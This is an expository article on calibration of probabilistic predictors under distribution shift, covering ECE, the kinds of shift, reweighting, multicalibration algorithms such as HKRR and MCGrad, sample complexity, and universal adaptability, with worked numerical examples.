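# Multicalibration and multi-domain calibration under distribution shift

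## Calibration and the ways data can shift

A probabilistic predictor takes the features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood tests, and returns the probability of some outcome. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain. Predictors are often calibrated in the population where they were built but lose calibration in another hospital or country, or in the same place a few years later. Multicalibration and multi-domain calibration are two attempts to keep predictors calibrated across such changes.

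### Defining and measuring calibration

Write f for the predictor, x for the features of a case, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every value v that f outputs,

$$E[\,y \mid f(x) = v\,] = v.$$

In words: collect all the cases that received the prediction v, and their average outcome is v.

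Calibration is useful when someone has to act on a forecast. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. A person who knew the true probability of rain, p, would carry the umbrella whenever 0.1(1 − p) ≤ 0.9p, or equivalently p ≥ 0.1. A person who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than apply the same threshold to the forecast, and doesn't need to know how the forecast was made.

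Real predictors are only roughly calibrated, and the most common measure of how far they miss is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the predicted and the observed rate:

$$\text{ECE} = E\,\big|\,E[\,y \mid f(x)\,] - f(x)\,\big|.$$

In a finite dataset, few cases share the same prediction, so analysts group the predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients fall in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.80, and 75% of them have the disease. The other 700 fall in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.20, and 22% have it. The ECE is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.029.

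A predictor can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. Suppose a clinic has two equally common groups of patients, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second have the disease, for a base rate of 70%. A model that predicts 0.7 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor distinguish one patient from another. A model that predicts 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. Both models have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better, and it is 0.21 for the constant model and 0.17 for the other.

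In the same clinic, a change too small for a doctor to notice can greatly change the ECE. If the constant model instead gives 0.701 to the first group and 0.699 to the second, its ECE by the exact definition jumps from 0 to 0.199, because it now has two distinct outputs, each wrong by 0.199. The computed ECE depends on the bins. With five equal bins, both outputs fall between 0.6 and 0.8, and the computed ECE is still 0. With ten, an edge at 0.7 separates them, and the computed ECE is 0.199. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this dependence on binning as a major limitation of ECE, along with its sensitivity to small test sets, and report the Brier score beside it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, uses ECE only as a secondary diagnostic, partly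 so that an uninformative constant predictor can't look strong.

### Three kinds of shift

The source is the population that supplied the labelled data, and the target is the population where people use the predictor. A domain is one of several distinct origins of data, such as a hospital or a country (some papers say "environment"), and a source may pool several domains. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, sort the differences between source and target by what changes and what stays fixed:

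- **Covariate shift.** The mix of features changes, while the outcome rate given the features stays the same. A hospital trains a model on elderly patients and then uses it on younger ones, and a given set of findings still carries the same risk.
- **Label shift.** The base rate of the outcome changes, while sick patients look the way sick patients looked before, and likewise for healthy ones. An outbreak makes a disease much more common without altering its symptoms.
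- **Concept shift.** The outcome rate given the observed features changes. New clinical guidelines lead doctors to a different diagnosis for a patient with the same features.

Label shift damages calibration in a predictable way. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis underpredicts risk in a hospital where 20% do. If this is pure label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the error. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the odds for any given set of findings rise by the same factor. Findings that meant a risk of 0.50 in the first hospital mean a risk of 0.69 in the second.

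Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds, so one number corrects the whole model. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, made this kind of correction by updating only the model's intercept. The incidence was 2.4% in its Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in its Fuzhou cohort. A difference in incidence doesn't prove label shift, though. A cohort with more high-risk patients would also have a higher incidence, and that would be covariate shift.

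Concept shift is the hardest of the three because the relation between features and outcomes changes from source to target. More source data won't reveal the new relation. The analyst needs outcomes from the target, or an assumption that restricts how the relation can change.

A calibrated model can lose its calibration under covariate shift, even though the risk for each set of features stays the same. A model that had every one of those risks exactly right would stay calibrated in any target population, but calibration is a much weaker property.

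### How a change of mix breaks calibration

In the earlier example, a clinic has two groups of patients and a model that predicts 0.7 for everybody. A second clinic now adopts the model, and the second group makes up 80% of its patients.

| | True rate | Prediction | Share of source | Share of target | Target share ÷ source share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
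| Second group | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In the source, the observed rate among patients given a prediction of 0.7 was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. In the target it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The model now overpredicts by 12 percentage points, although no patient's risk has changed. If the first group had grown to 80% instead, the rate would have been 0.82 and the model would have underpredicted by the same amount.

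The model was always wrong about both groups, with predictions 0.2 too low for one and 0.2 too high for the other. These errors cancel only when the groups are mixed 50:50. The model that predicts 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other has neither error, so it stays calibrated whatever the mix.

This example is covariate shift if the records include group membership. If they don't, the analyst sees patients with identical features whose outcome rate fell from 0.70 to 0.58, which is concept shift by definition. The same event can therefore be either kind of shift, and the remedy below works only if the records include the relevant feature.

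### Reweighting the source

The last column of the table holds the density ratio, w: how many times more common a case is in the target than in the source. An analyst who has outcomes only from the source can use it to work out the rate in the target, by counting each source patient w times. In the example:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.5 \;=\; 0.18 + 0.40 \;=\; 0.58.$$

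This is the target rate, computed without any outcomes from the target. It works because the source share cancels. For the first group, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is its share of the target. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, start from the general version. For any bounded function of the features, the w-weighted average over the source equals the plain average over the target. Under covariate shift, the outcome rate given x is such a function, and it is the same in both populations.

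Statisticians also use the weights to fit models, a method called importance weighting. It multiplies each source case's squared error by its weight w, and the model that minimises the weighted total suits the target. If the model must be a constant, weighting changes the best constant from 0.70 to 0.58.

In practice the analyst has to estimate w. One common way is to pool equal numbers of unlabelled cases from source and target and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's estimated probability that a case with given features came from the source is the propensity score, e, and w = (1 − e)/e. In the example, e is 5/7 for the first group and 5/13 for the second, which recovers the weights 0.4 and 1.6.

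All of this requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case found in the target also occurs in the source. If the second clinic also treats a third group that the first clinic never saw, no weighting of the first clinic's data can provide outcomes for those patients. Adil and Błasiok point out that if source and target have no cases in common, estimating the target average is impossible even when both distributions are known exactly.

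Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If the second group were 1% of the source and 80% of the target, each of its source patients would count 80 times, and the estimate would depend on very few patients. The weights can even be unbounded. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example with one feature x between 0 and 1, spread evenly in the source and with density −log x in the target. Every value above 0 occurs in both populations, but w grows without limit as x approaches 0. They instead compare the target with a mixture of source and target, because that ratio is bounded (by 2 for a half-and-half mixture). They estimate the bounded ratio, cap the estimate, and convert the result back into an estimate of w.

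Even when reweighting works, it works for only one target at a time. A third clinic with a different mix would need its own unlabelled data and its own weights.

### A model left alone for eight years

Real populations change in several ways at once. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, trained a model on 379,903 responses from the 2016 round of a large US health survey. The model uses 19 features, such as age, income and smoking, to predict whether a person has lost six or more permanent teeth. They then tested the unchanged model on later rounds of the survey, up to 2024.

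The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Calibration got much worse. ECE rose about fivefold, from 0.007 to 0.035, and the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model was predicting about 127 cases for every 100 that occurred. Someone who monitored only the AUC would probably have kept using the model.

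It is hard to say which kind of shift was responsible, but it was most likely a mixture. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of smokers fell from 14.6% to 10.8%, and the share of people with severe tooth loss fell from 20.2% to 16.3%. Lam and colleagues also trained a separate model on the 2024 data, and its curves relating smoking and age to risk differed from those of 2016, which suggests some concept shift. Part of the drift could come from measurement, because the survey changed how it reached people over the same years and respondents reported their own tooth loss.

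The standard fix is to recalibrate the model on outcomes from the target population. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, recalibrated equations that estimate ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, using a Chinese cohort of 79,497 people. Among men, the American PCE equations overestimated risk by 34.9%, and the newer American PREVENT equations underestimated it by 29.4%. After the researchers adjusted the equations on 60% of the cohort, predictions for the remaining 40% matched outcomes better. But the adjustment required ten years of follow-up in the target population, which a clinic that wants to use a model this year doesn't have.

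Researchers have proposed two ways to prepare a predictor for distribution shift using labelled data from the source alone. Multicalibration means calibrating the predictor on many overlapping subgroups, so that its overall calibration doesn't rely on opposite errors that cancel out only under the current mix of subgroups. Multi-domain calibration means calibrating it on each of several training domains, in the hope that if a prediction of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% rate in every training hospital, it will also do so in a new one.

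## Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each group on a list that the modeller chooses in advance. This rules out errors that cancel across those groups, like those of the clinic model that predicts 0.7 for everyone. Multiaccuracy is a weaker version that needs less data. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed the stronger notion as a standard of fairness, so that a lender's model, for example, wouldn't systematically underestimate how often members of a minority repay their loans. An earlier version (2017) was titled *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, where "computationally-identifiable" describes groups that a reasonably simple program can pick out from the features.

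### Yes-or-no groups

Let G be a group, meaning a set of cases that share certain features, such as women over 60. The list may contain many groups, and they may overlap. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction in each group matches the average outcome there:

$$E[\,y - f(x) \mid x \in G\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } G \text{ on the list.}$$

It is multicalibrated if the match holds separately at each predicted value:

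$$E[\,y \mid f(x) = v,\ x \in G\,] = v \quad \text{for every } G \text{ and every } v.$$

Averaging the second condition over v gives the first, so every multicalibrated predictor is multiaccurate. The reverse is false. Suppose a predictor gives only two scores, 0.3 and 0.7, to the members of two groups:

| Score | Group | Share of all cases | True rate | True rate − score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
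| 0.3 | A | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.25 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | B | 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The groups are equally common at each score, so the observed rates are 0.3 and 0.7 and the predictor is calibrated. Each group also has equal numbers at both scores, so its average prediction is 0.5, the same as its average outcome. That makes the predictor multiaccurate for A and B. It isn't multicalibrated, because only 20% of the people in A with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The scores are too close to 0.5 for A and too far from it for B. A doctor who uses the scores to treat everyone with a risk above 0.25 would mistakenly treat everyone in A with a score of 0.3.

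Multicalibration can also be defined by comparing each real outcome with the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability f(x). Gopalan and Hu explain that a predictor is multicalibrated exactly when nobody who sees only a case's group, score and outcome could tell the real outcomes from the coin tosses. In the table, an observer could tell them apart, because the coins would land heads for 30% of A's low scorers, which differs from the group's real rate at that score.

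The 2018 definition allows a gap of up to α at each score. It also allows a gap of any size for a fraction α of each group, since some scores are too rare to check.

### Real-valued group functions

A group function g(x) generalises a list of members. If g is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, it describes a yes-or-no group, but it can also take values in between, or be something like age on a scale from 0 to 1. The two conditions, with a permitted error α, become

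$$\big|E[\,g(x)\,(y - f(x))\,]\big| \le \alpha \qquad \text{(multiaccuracy)}$$

$$\sum_v \Pr[f(x)=v]\;\big|E[\,g(x)\,(y - v) \mid f(x)=v\,]\big| \le \alpha \qquad \text{(multicalibration)}$$

for every g in the chosen class. Suppose the class contains scaled age and the constant function 1. With α = 0, multiaccuracy means that the prediction errors have no correlation with age, and multicalibration means that they have none at any score. The density ratio between two populations is also a function of the features, which is how these definitions come to bear on distribution shift.

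*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) squares the inner expectation in the second condition instead of taking its absolute value. For group functions between −1 and 1, the absolute version of the error lies between the squared version and its square root. A multicalibration error of 0.01 on the squared scale could therefore be as large as 0.1 on the absolute scale, so comparing α between two papers requires checking which scale each uses.

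The same permitted error is a weaker guarantee for smaller groups. In the two-score example, the multicalibration error for A is only 0.05, although every score in A is off by 0.1, because the formula averages over the whole population and B contributes zero. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the error can't exceed 0.01, however wrong the group's predictions are.

### Overlapping groups

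If the groups were disjoint, the modeller could calibrate each one separately. When groups overlap, correcting the predictions for one also changes them for the members it shares with another. For example, a model might start by predicting 0.5 for four equally common kinds of patient. The four overlapping groups on the list are women, men, people under 50 and people over 50.

| | True rate | Start | After correcting women | After correcting under-50s | After correcting over-50s |
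| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women under 50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Women over 50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Men under 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Men over 50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

At the start, the average for under-50s is right and the average for women is 0.1 too low. Raising the predictions for women makes the average for under-50s 0.05 too high. Lowering the predictions for under-50s then makes the average for women slightly too low again, and the last correction fixes this. At the end, all four averages are right and the model is multiaccurate, but each row's prediction is still off by 0.05. Only a finer list of groups or a check at each score would expose those errors.

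Splitting the population into every possible combination of groups would avoid the interference, but 20 yes-or-no groups can produce over a million combinations, most of them with no data.

Could two groups make contradictory demands, so that no predictor satisfies both? They can't, as long as the groups depend on features alone. Write p\*(x) for the true conditional probability, E[y | x]. Once x is known, g(x) is a fixed number, so

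$$E[\,g(x)(y - p^*(x)) \mid p^*(x)=v\,] = E[\,g(x)(E[y\mid x] - p^*(x)) \mid p^*(x)=v\,] = 0.$$

The true probability therefore satisfies any list of these conditions at once. The argument fails if a group depends on the outcome. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, give the example of the cases that a model misclassifies. Any imperfect model is miscalibrated on that group, and requiring calibration there might amount to requiring perfect prediction.

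The argument also depends on predicting an average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can fail for variances. Suppose the outcome is always 1 in one half of the population and always 2 in the other. The true conditional variance is 0 for everyone, but predicting 0 for everyone is miscalibrated because the variance across the whole population is 0.25. Predicting the mean along with the variance solves the problem, because the two halves then receive different predictions.

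Multicalibration is usually a much weaker requirement than predicting the true probabilities. If the groups are randomly chosen subsets of the population, a constant prediction equal to the base rate is approximately multicalibrated. Globus-Harris and colleagues worked out when a class of group functions is rich enough that a multicalibrated predictor must equal the true probability. The condition is that in any part of the population where the true probability varies, some function in the class predicts outcomes better than the best constant.

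### Auditing and correcting

Hebert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm, which later papers call HKRR after the initials of its four inventors. In outline:

1. Start with any predictor and round its scores to a grid.
2. For each group and each score, compute the bias b, the average of y − f(x) among the group's cases with that score. Skip any set of cases that holds less than some minimum share of the population.
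3. If no remaining bias is larger than α in either direction, stop.
4. Otherwise pick a set with a larger bias, add b to the predictions of its members, round again, and return to step 2.

Since corrections interfere with each other, it isn't obvious that this process ever ends. It does, because each correction lowers the squared error of the whole predictor. Take a set R that contains a share m of the population and has bias b. Adding b to its predictions lowers the squared error by

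$$m\,E\big[(y-f)^2 - (y-f-b)^2 \mid R\big] = m\,(2b \cdot b - b^2) = m\,b^2.$$

In the two-score example, each row has m = 0.25 and b = ±0.1, so each correction lowers the squared error by 0.0025. Four corrections take it from 0.21 to 0.20, and the predictions then equal the true rates. In general, squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. If every corrected set holds at least a share μ of the population and has a bias larger than α, there can be at most 1/(μα²) corrections, which is 10,000 for μ = 0.01 and α = 0.1. Rounding cancels a little of each reduction in error, so the grid has to be fine enough that each correction still lowers the error overall.

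The same calculation shows that correcting a true bias never increases squared error. If multicalibration reduces accuracy in practice, it is because the algorithm estimated the biases from too little data or the modeller held data out of training to estimate them.

Step 2 is easy with 20 groups, but some classes, such as all groups that a small decision tree can define, have too many groups to list. The algorithm then needs an auditor, a learning procedure that looks for a group function correlated with the current errors. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues showed that this search is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever the class contains a better one. This is computationally hard for some classes, but ordinary regression methods often do it well enough.

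The auditor also determines what kinds of correction the algorithm makes. In the general scheme of *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a linear regression finds linear corrections within a band of scores, while a tree finds corrections for boxes of features and scores. The auditor fits candidate corrections on one portion of the data, and the algorithm uses a second portion to identify the worst violation and decide whether it is large enough to correct. Without the second portion, the algorithm could keep making corrections based on random noise.

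### Boosting versions

Boosting builds a strong predictor from many weak ones, each fixing some of the errors left by those before it. Audit-and-correct has this form, and two later algorithms use standard regression tools for the whole process.

For each score, LSBoost, from Globus-Harris and colleagues, runs an ordinary regression on the cases with that score and replaces the score with the regression's predictions. It then rounds the results to a grid and repeats the process until the squared error stops falling. Regression is suitable because, if the class of group functions contains every rescaled and shifted version of its members, a predictor is multicalibrated exactly when, for every score v, no function in the class predicts the outcomes of the cases with that score with lower squared error than the constant v does. In the two-score example, a regression on group membership among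 the cases scored 0.3 returns 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and one round is enough.

MCGrad (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm developed at Meta, doesn't need a list of groups, only the features that matter. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a widely used method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors. When the sum of trees is well fitted, its errors have almost no correlation with any further tree on the same features. MCGrad gives the trees the base model's prediction as an extra feature, so a branch can pick out "women over 60 with a score between 0.2 and 0.3", the kind of set on which multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated.

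One round isn't enough because it removes bias at each value of the old prediction, but the correction changes the predictions. MCGrad therefore feeds each round's output into the next. It stops when another round would raise the log loss on held-out data. Log loss heavily penalizes predictions that are confident and wrong. If the first round would raise it, MCGrad returns the original model. On four of the largest benchmark datasets, MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds. On six of the 11 datasets, the multicalibration error was more than twice as high when it stopped after one round than when it ran in full.

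Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, worked out which corrections such an algorithm must be able to make. Corrections that depend only on the features, and not on the current score, give multiaccuracy. Corrections confined to an interval of scores give multicalibration, provided the final predictions are rounded. The two-score example shows why the first kind falls short. A's average error is already zero, so adding a constant to all of A's predictions can only make them worse. Calibrating A's predictions requires lowering the one at 0.3 and raising the one at 0.7.

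### How much data it takes

A rough calculation shows why multicalibration needs more data than multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy involves one average per group. With n cases, the uncertainty of that average is around 1/√n, so reducing it to ε takes about ε⁻² cases. A multicalibrated predictor may need around 1/ε different scores. If they are equally common, each has about nε cases, and the uncertainty of the rate at each score is around 1/√(nε). Reducing that to ε takes about ε⁻³ cases in total.

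Collina and colleagues confirmed this rough answer in 2026. They proved that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer than ε⁻³ cases, even with fairly few groups, and that existing algorithms achieve this rate. The number of groups matters much less than the precision, because the required number of cases depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups. Lu and colleagues extended the result to predictors that output several linked quantities. For k quantities, the rate is ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾, so predicting a mean, a variance and a skewness together takes about ε⁻⁵ cases.

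Until recently, though, the algorithms that reached ε⁻³ produced randomised predictors, which could give two patients with identical records different risk estimates. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, report that the best earlier rate for a deterministic predictor was about ε⁻⁶. At that rate, halving the permitted error takes 64 times as much data, compared with 8 times at ε⁻³.

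Tossing the coins once, in advance, and keeping the results removes the randomness but can make the predictor miscalibrated, as an example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half of all cases are of type 1 and never have the outcome, and the other half are of type 2 and always have it. A predictor gives type 1 a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and swaps these probabilities for type 2. It is perfectly calibrated, because type 2 makes up a third of the cases scored 1/3 and two thirds of those scored 2/3. But if the predictor can use only one of those scores for each type, its ECE is at least 1/6.

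Fixing the coins causes trouble when some types of case make up a large share of the population. The errors average out if every case is rare, and the algorithm can estimate a case's outcome rate directly if the case is common enough. A wide range of cases are too common for the first approach and too rare for the second. Noarov and Roth's algorithm handles the whole range by computing a confidence interval for each case's outcome rate, narrow for common cases and as wide as 0 to 1 for rare ones. It then builds a randomised predictor that may only give scores near the interval, which leaves little randomness for common cases, where it would do harm. Fixing the coins at the end gives a deterministic predictor at the ε⁻³ rate.

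Most software uses boosting, which is less sample-efficient in theory. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon give a sample complexity of ε⁻⁴ or worse for standard boosting methods, and their analysis of the MCGrad approach doesn't necessarily improve on that. These worst-case rates ignore constant factors, so they help explain why multicalibration needs a lot of data, but a hospital can't use them to calculate how many records it needs.

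### Measuring it on real data

The simplest measure is the largest ECE in any group, but it is unreliable for small groups. Among 25 people who all have a true risk of 0.5, chance will typically move the observed rate about 0.1 away from 0.5, so the largest ECE across 20 such groups will be high even for a perfect model. Hansen and colleagues report the largest ECE alongside a smoothed version that averages over nearby scores and doesn't need bins. On their small datasets, the choice between the two sometimes changed which method looked best, but on datasets of more than 100,000 cases it almost never did.

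In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that takes noise into account. They sort a group's members by score, keep a running total of y − f(x), and divide the distance between the total's highest and lowest points by the number of people. For group A in the two-score example, the total per person falls to −0.05 over the low scorers and climbs back to 0 over the high scorers, so the measure is 0.05 even though the errors add up to zero. They then divide each group's result by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in a calibrated group of that size, and report the worst group. In their experiments, the measure was mostly noise without this second division.

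This gives less weight to small groups, so a real problem in a small group can go unnoticed until the larger groups are fixed. The scale also measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, not how much harm the miscalibration does. An error of 0.05 might be 2 standard deviations in one group and 20 in a group a hundred times larger.

### Is post-processing necessary?

Most multicalibration algorithms adjust a model after it has been trained, usually with data held back from training. Hansen and colleagues asked whether this is worth doing. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. They also ran a smaller set of experiments on images and text, and tried isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts scores to fit the observed rates without reversing their order.

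The table gives the largest smoothed calibration error in any group on MEPS, a dataset of about 11,000 records on medical spending and visits. Lower values are better.

| Base model | No post-processing | HKRR | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
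| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

HKRR didn't help the first three models, which were already well calibrated, but it helped the three badly calibrated ones a lot. Yet its result is the same for all six, as is its accuracy of 83.5%. The most likely explanation is that the search over settings, which could give HKRR from 5% to 100% of the training data, gave it all the data. The base models would then have contributed nothing, and HKRR would have replaced the naive Bayes model rather than repaired it.

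Results on other datasets were more favourable. On HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications, post-processing lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. Holding back 40% of the training data gave neural networks on HMDA their lowest worst-group error, but their accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than with 10% held back, which gave the highest accuracy. On images and text, HKRR lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that detects cancer in tissue slides, and from 0.060 to 0.043 for a language model that flags toxic comments. Isotonic regression did better on the toxic comments, lowering the error to 0.032.

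Ordinary training might suffice because a simple correction to any violation of multicalibration lowers the squared error, and a flexible model that has already minimised its loss should have few such corrections left to make. Isotonic regression can also help when the groups share the same kind of miscalibration. It can't help in the two-score example, though, because it has to give everyone with a score of 0.3 the same new score.

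Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict Hansen's. They started from logistic regression on 11 datasets and measured the error over a large collection of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced the error by 56% on average, isotonic regression by 10% and HKRR by 1%. MCGrad also improved log loss and never made it worse on these datasets. When the test used only the groups from Hansen's study, which HKRR had access to and MCGrad didn't, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and HKRR by 36%.

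The two studies conflict less than that suggests. On MEPS, where Hansen found little to gain, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3%. Its largest gain, 93%, was on a census dataset with 3.2 million records, about 16 times as many as in Hansen's largest tabular dataset. Tax and colleagues also used the noise-adjusted measure, which gives a higher value for the same miscalibration when the dataset is larger. Both sets of results fit the view that older algorithms often do little to improve a decent model on a small tabular dataset, and that a better algorithm with a lot of data can do much more.

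Their strongest evidence comes from models in use at Meta. In live tests, MCGrad beat Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the scores, on 24 of 27 models. The models were boosted trees, a much stronger starting point than logistic regression. The tests compared predictive performance rather than calibration within groups, so they show that the corrections were useful but not how multicalibrated the models became.

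Ye and Li reply to a slightly different claim, that an accurate model has nothing left to correct. In their simulations, random forests often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger biases within groups. A linear model that includes group membership as a feature must have an average error of zero in each group of its training data, but a random forest need not. When Ye and Li removed group membership from the features, the linear model lost this advantage. Hansen's finding was about models that are already well calibrated, so the simulations limit its scope more than they refute it. If a model is already finished, it makes sense to measure the error in each group first and post-process if it is large.

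All of these comparisons, and MCGrad's safeguard against doing harm, assume that the test data resemble the data used for the corrections. When Tax and colleagues evaluated MCGrad on 120 more models at Meta, ECE fell for 86% of them, but for the worst tenth it rose by at least 7.6%. They examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. In some cases the two datasets had clearly come from different populations.

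## Estimating averages in unseen populations

A correction that works in one population can fail in another, as happened with some of the models at Meta. But a correction made on the source alone holds up in many other populations when the task is to estimate an average, such as the share of a region's residents who will die within 15 years. Each resident's predicted risk doesn't have to be right. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that a multiaccurate predictor can estimate these averages about as well as reweighting the source data for each new population.

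### One study, many hospitals

Suppose a research team has run a large medical study, and hospitals across the country want to know the average outcome among their own patients. Each hospital has its patients' features but not their outcomes.

An analyst who reweights must fit a separate propensity score for each hospital, usually by logistic regression. The alternative, which survey statisticians call imputation, is to train a predictor f once on the study data. Each hospital then runs f on its own patients and averages the predictions.

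| | Reweighting | Averaging predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data for fitting | Unlabelled cases from source and target | Labelled cases from the source |
| Data for the estimate | Labelled source cases, with weights | Unlabelled target cases |
| Work for each new target | Fit a new propensity score | Run the same predictor |

Kim and Kern argue in their slides, *Universal Adaptability*, that reweighting leaves most of the burden with the target communities, which may lack the data or staff for it. With a published predictor, the research team does that work instead, and nobody at the hospital needs access to the study's individual outcomes.

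An ordinary predictor isn't reliable enough for this, because its errors may cancel only under the source's mix of patients, like those of the clinic model that predicts 0.7 for everyone. Kim and colleagues therefore set a standard for f that they call universal adaptability. The analyst chooses a class of propensity scores, and f must satisfy

$$\big|E_T[f(x)] - E_T[y]\big| \;\le\; \big|E_S[\hat w(x)\,y] - E_T[y]\big| + \beta \quad \text{for every target } T.$$

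Here ŵ is the density ratio given by the best-fitting propensity score in the class. The average prediction's error in estimating the target's true average is at most β larger than the error from reweighting.

Under covariate shift, the true probability E[y | x] meets this standard with β = 0, because its average over any target population equals that population's average outcome. But learning this probability for every x is usually impossible, and doing so would protect against every possible covariate shift, more than the analyst asked for.

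### The theorem and its proof

Multiaccuracy is enough for estimating averages in unseen populations if the group functions are density ratios. Kim and colleagues state their theorem for "multicalibrated" predictors, but a footnote explains that they mean the weaker property often called multiaccuracy. Their class of group functions, C, contains the ratio (1 − σ)/σ for every propensity score σ in the chosen class. Each function c in C describes one possible target, so multiaccuracy tests the predictor f's average error on the source after reweighting the source to resemble each of these targets. The analyst does this before seeing any real target.

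If f passes these tests with a permitted error of α, the theorem says that in any target that differs from the source only by covariate shift, and that overlaps with it,

$$\big|E_T[f(x)] - E_T[y]\big| \;\le\; \alpha + \min_{c \in C} E_S\big|w(x) - c(x)\big|.$$

The last term is the misfit, the average distance between the true density ratio w and the closest ratio in the class. The proof takes a few lines. Let c be that closest ratio. Weighting by w turns an average over the target into an average over the source, so

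$$E_T[f - y] = E_S[w\,(f-y)] = E_S[c\,(f-y)] + E_S[(w-c)(f-y)].$$

Multiaccuracy keeps the first term on the right within α of zero. Predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so |f − y| is at most 1, and the second term can't exceed the average of |w − c|.

This bounds the error outright, so f is universally adaptable with β equal to the right-hand side. Reweighting with c instead of w gives an error of |E_S[(c − w)y]|, which is also at most the misfit. The two methods therefore have the same worst-case bound, apart from α, and either can be more accurate on a particular target.

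The bound is often larger than the actual error. Replacing y with the true probability in the second term doesn't change the average, so a poor fit between w and c adds error only where f is also wrong. The estimate can therefore be accurate if either the predictor is accurate or the class is well chosen.

### Right on average, wrong at each score

The two-score predictor from the discussion of multiaccuracy shows that the guarantee covers the overall average but not individual scores. The predictor is multiaccurate for groups A and B, although every score is off by 0.1 in each group. Suppose that A grows from 50% of the source to 80% of the target and the mix of scores within each group stays the same. The average prediction and the average outcome are both still 0.5, so the estimate is exact. But among people with a score of 0.3, the outcome rate falls from 0.30 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4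 = 0.24. A health department could still use the predictor to plan its budget, but the individual scores would mislead a doctor who relied on them. Keeping each score calibrated in the target requires full multicalibration.

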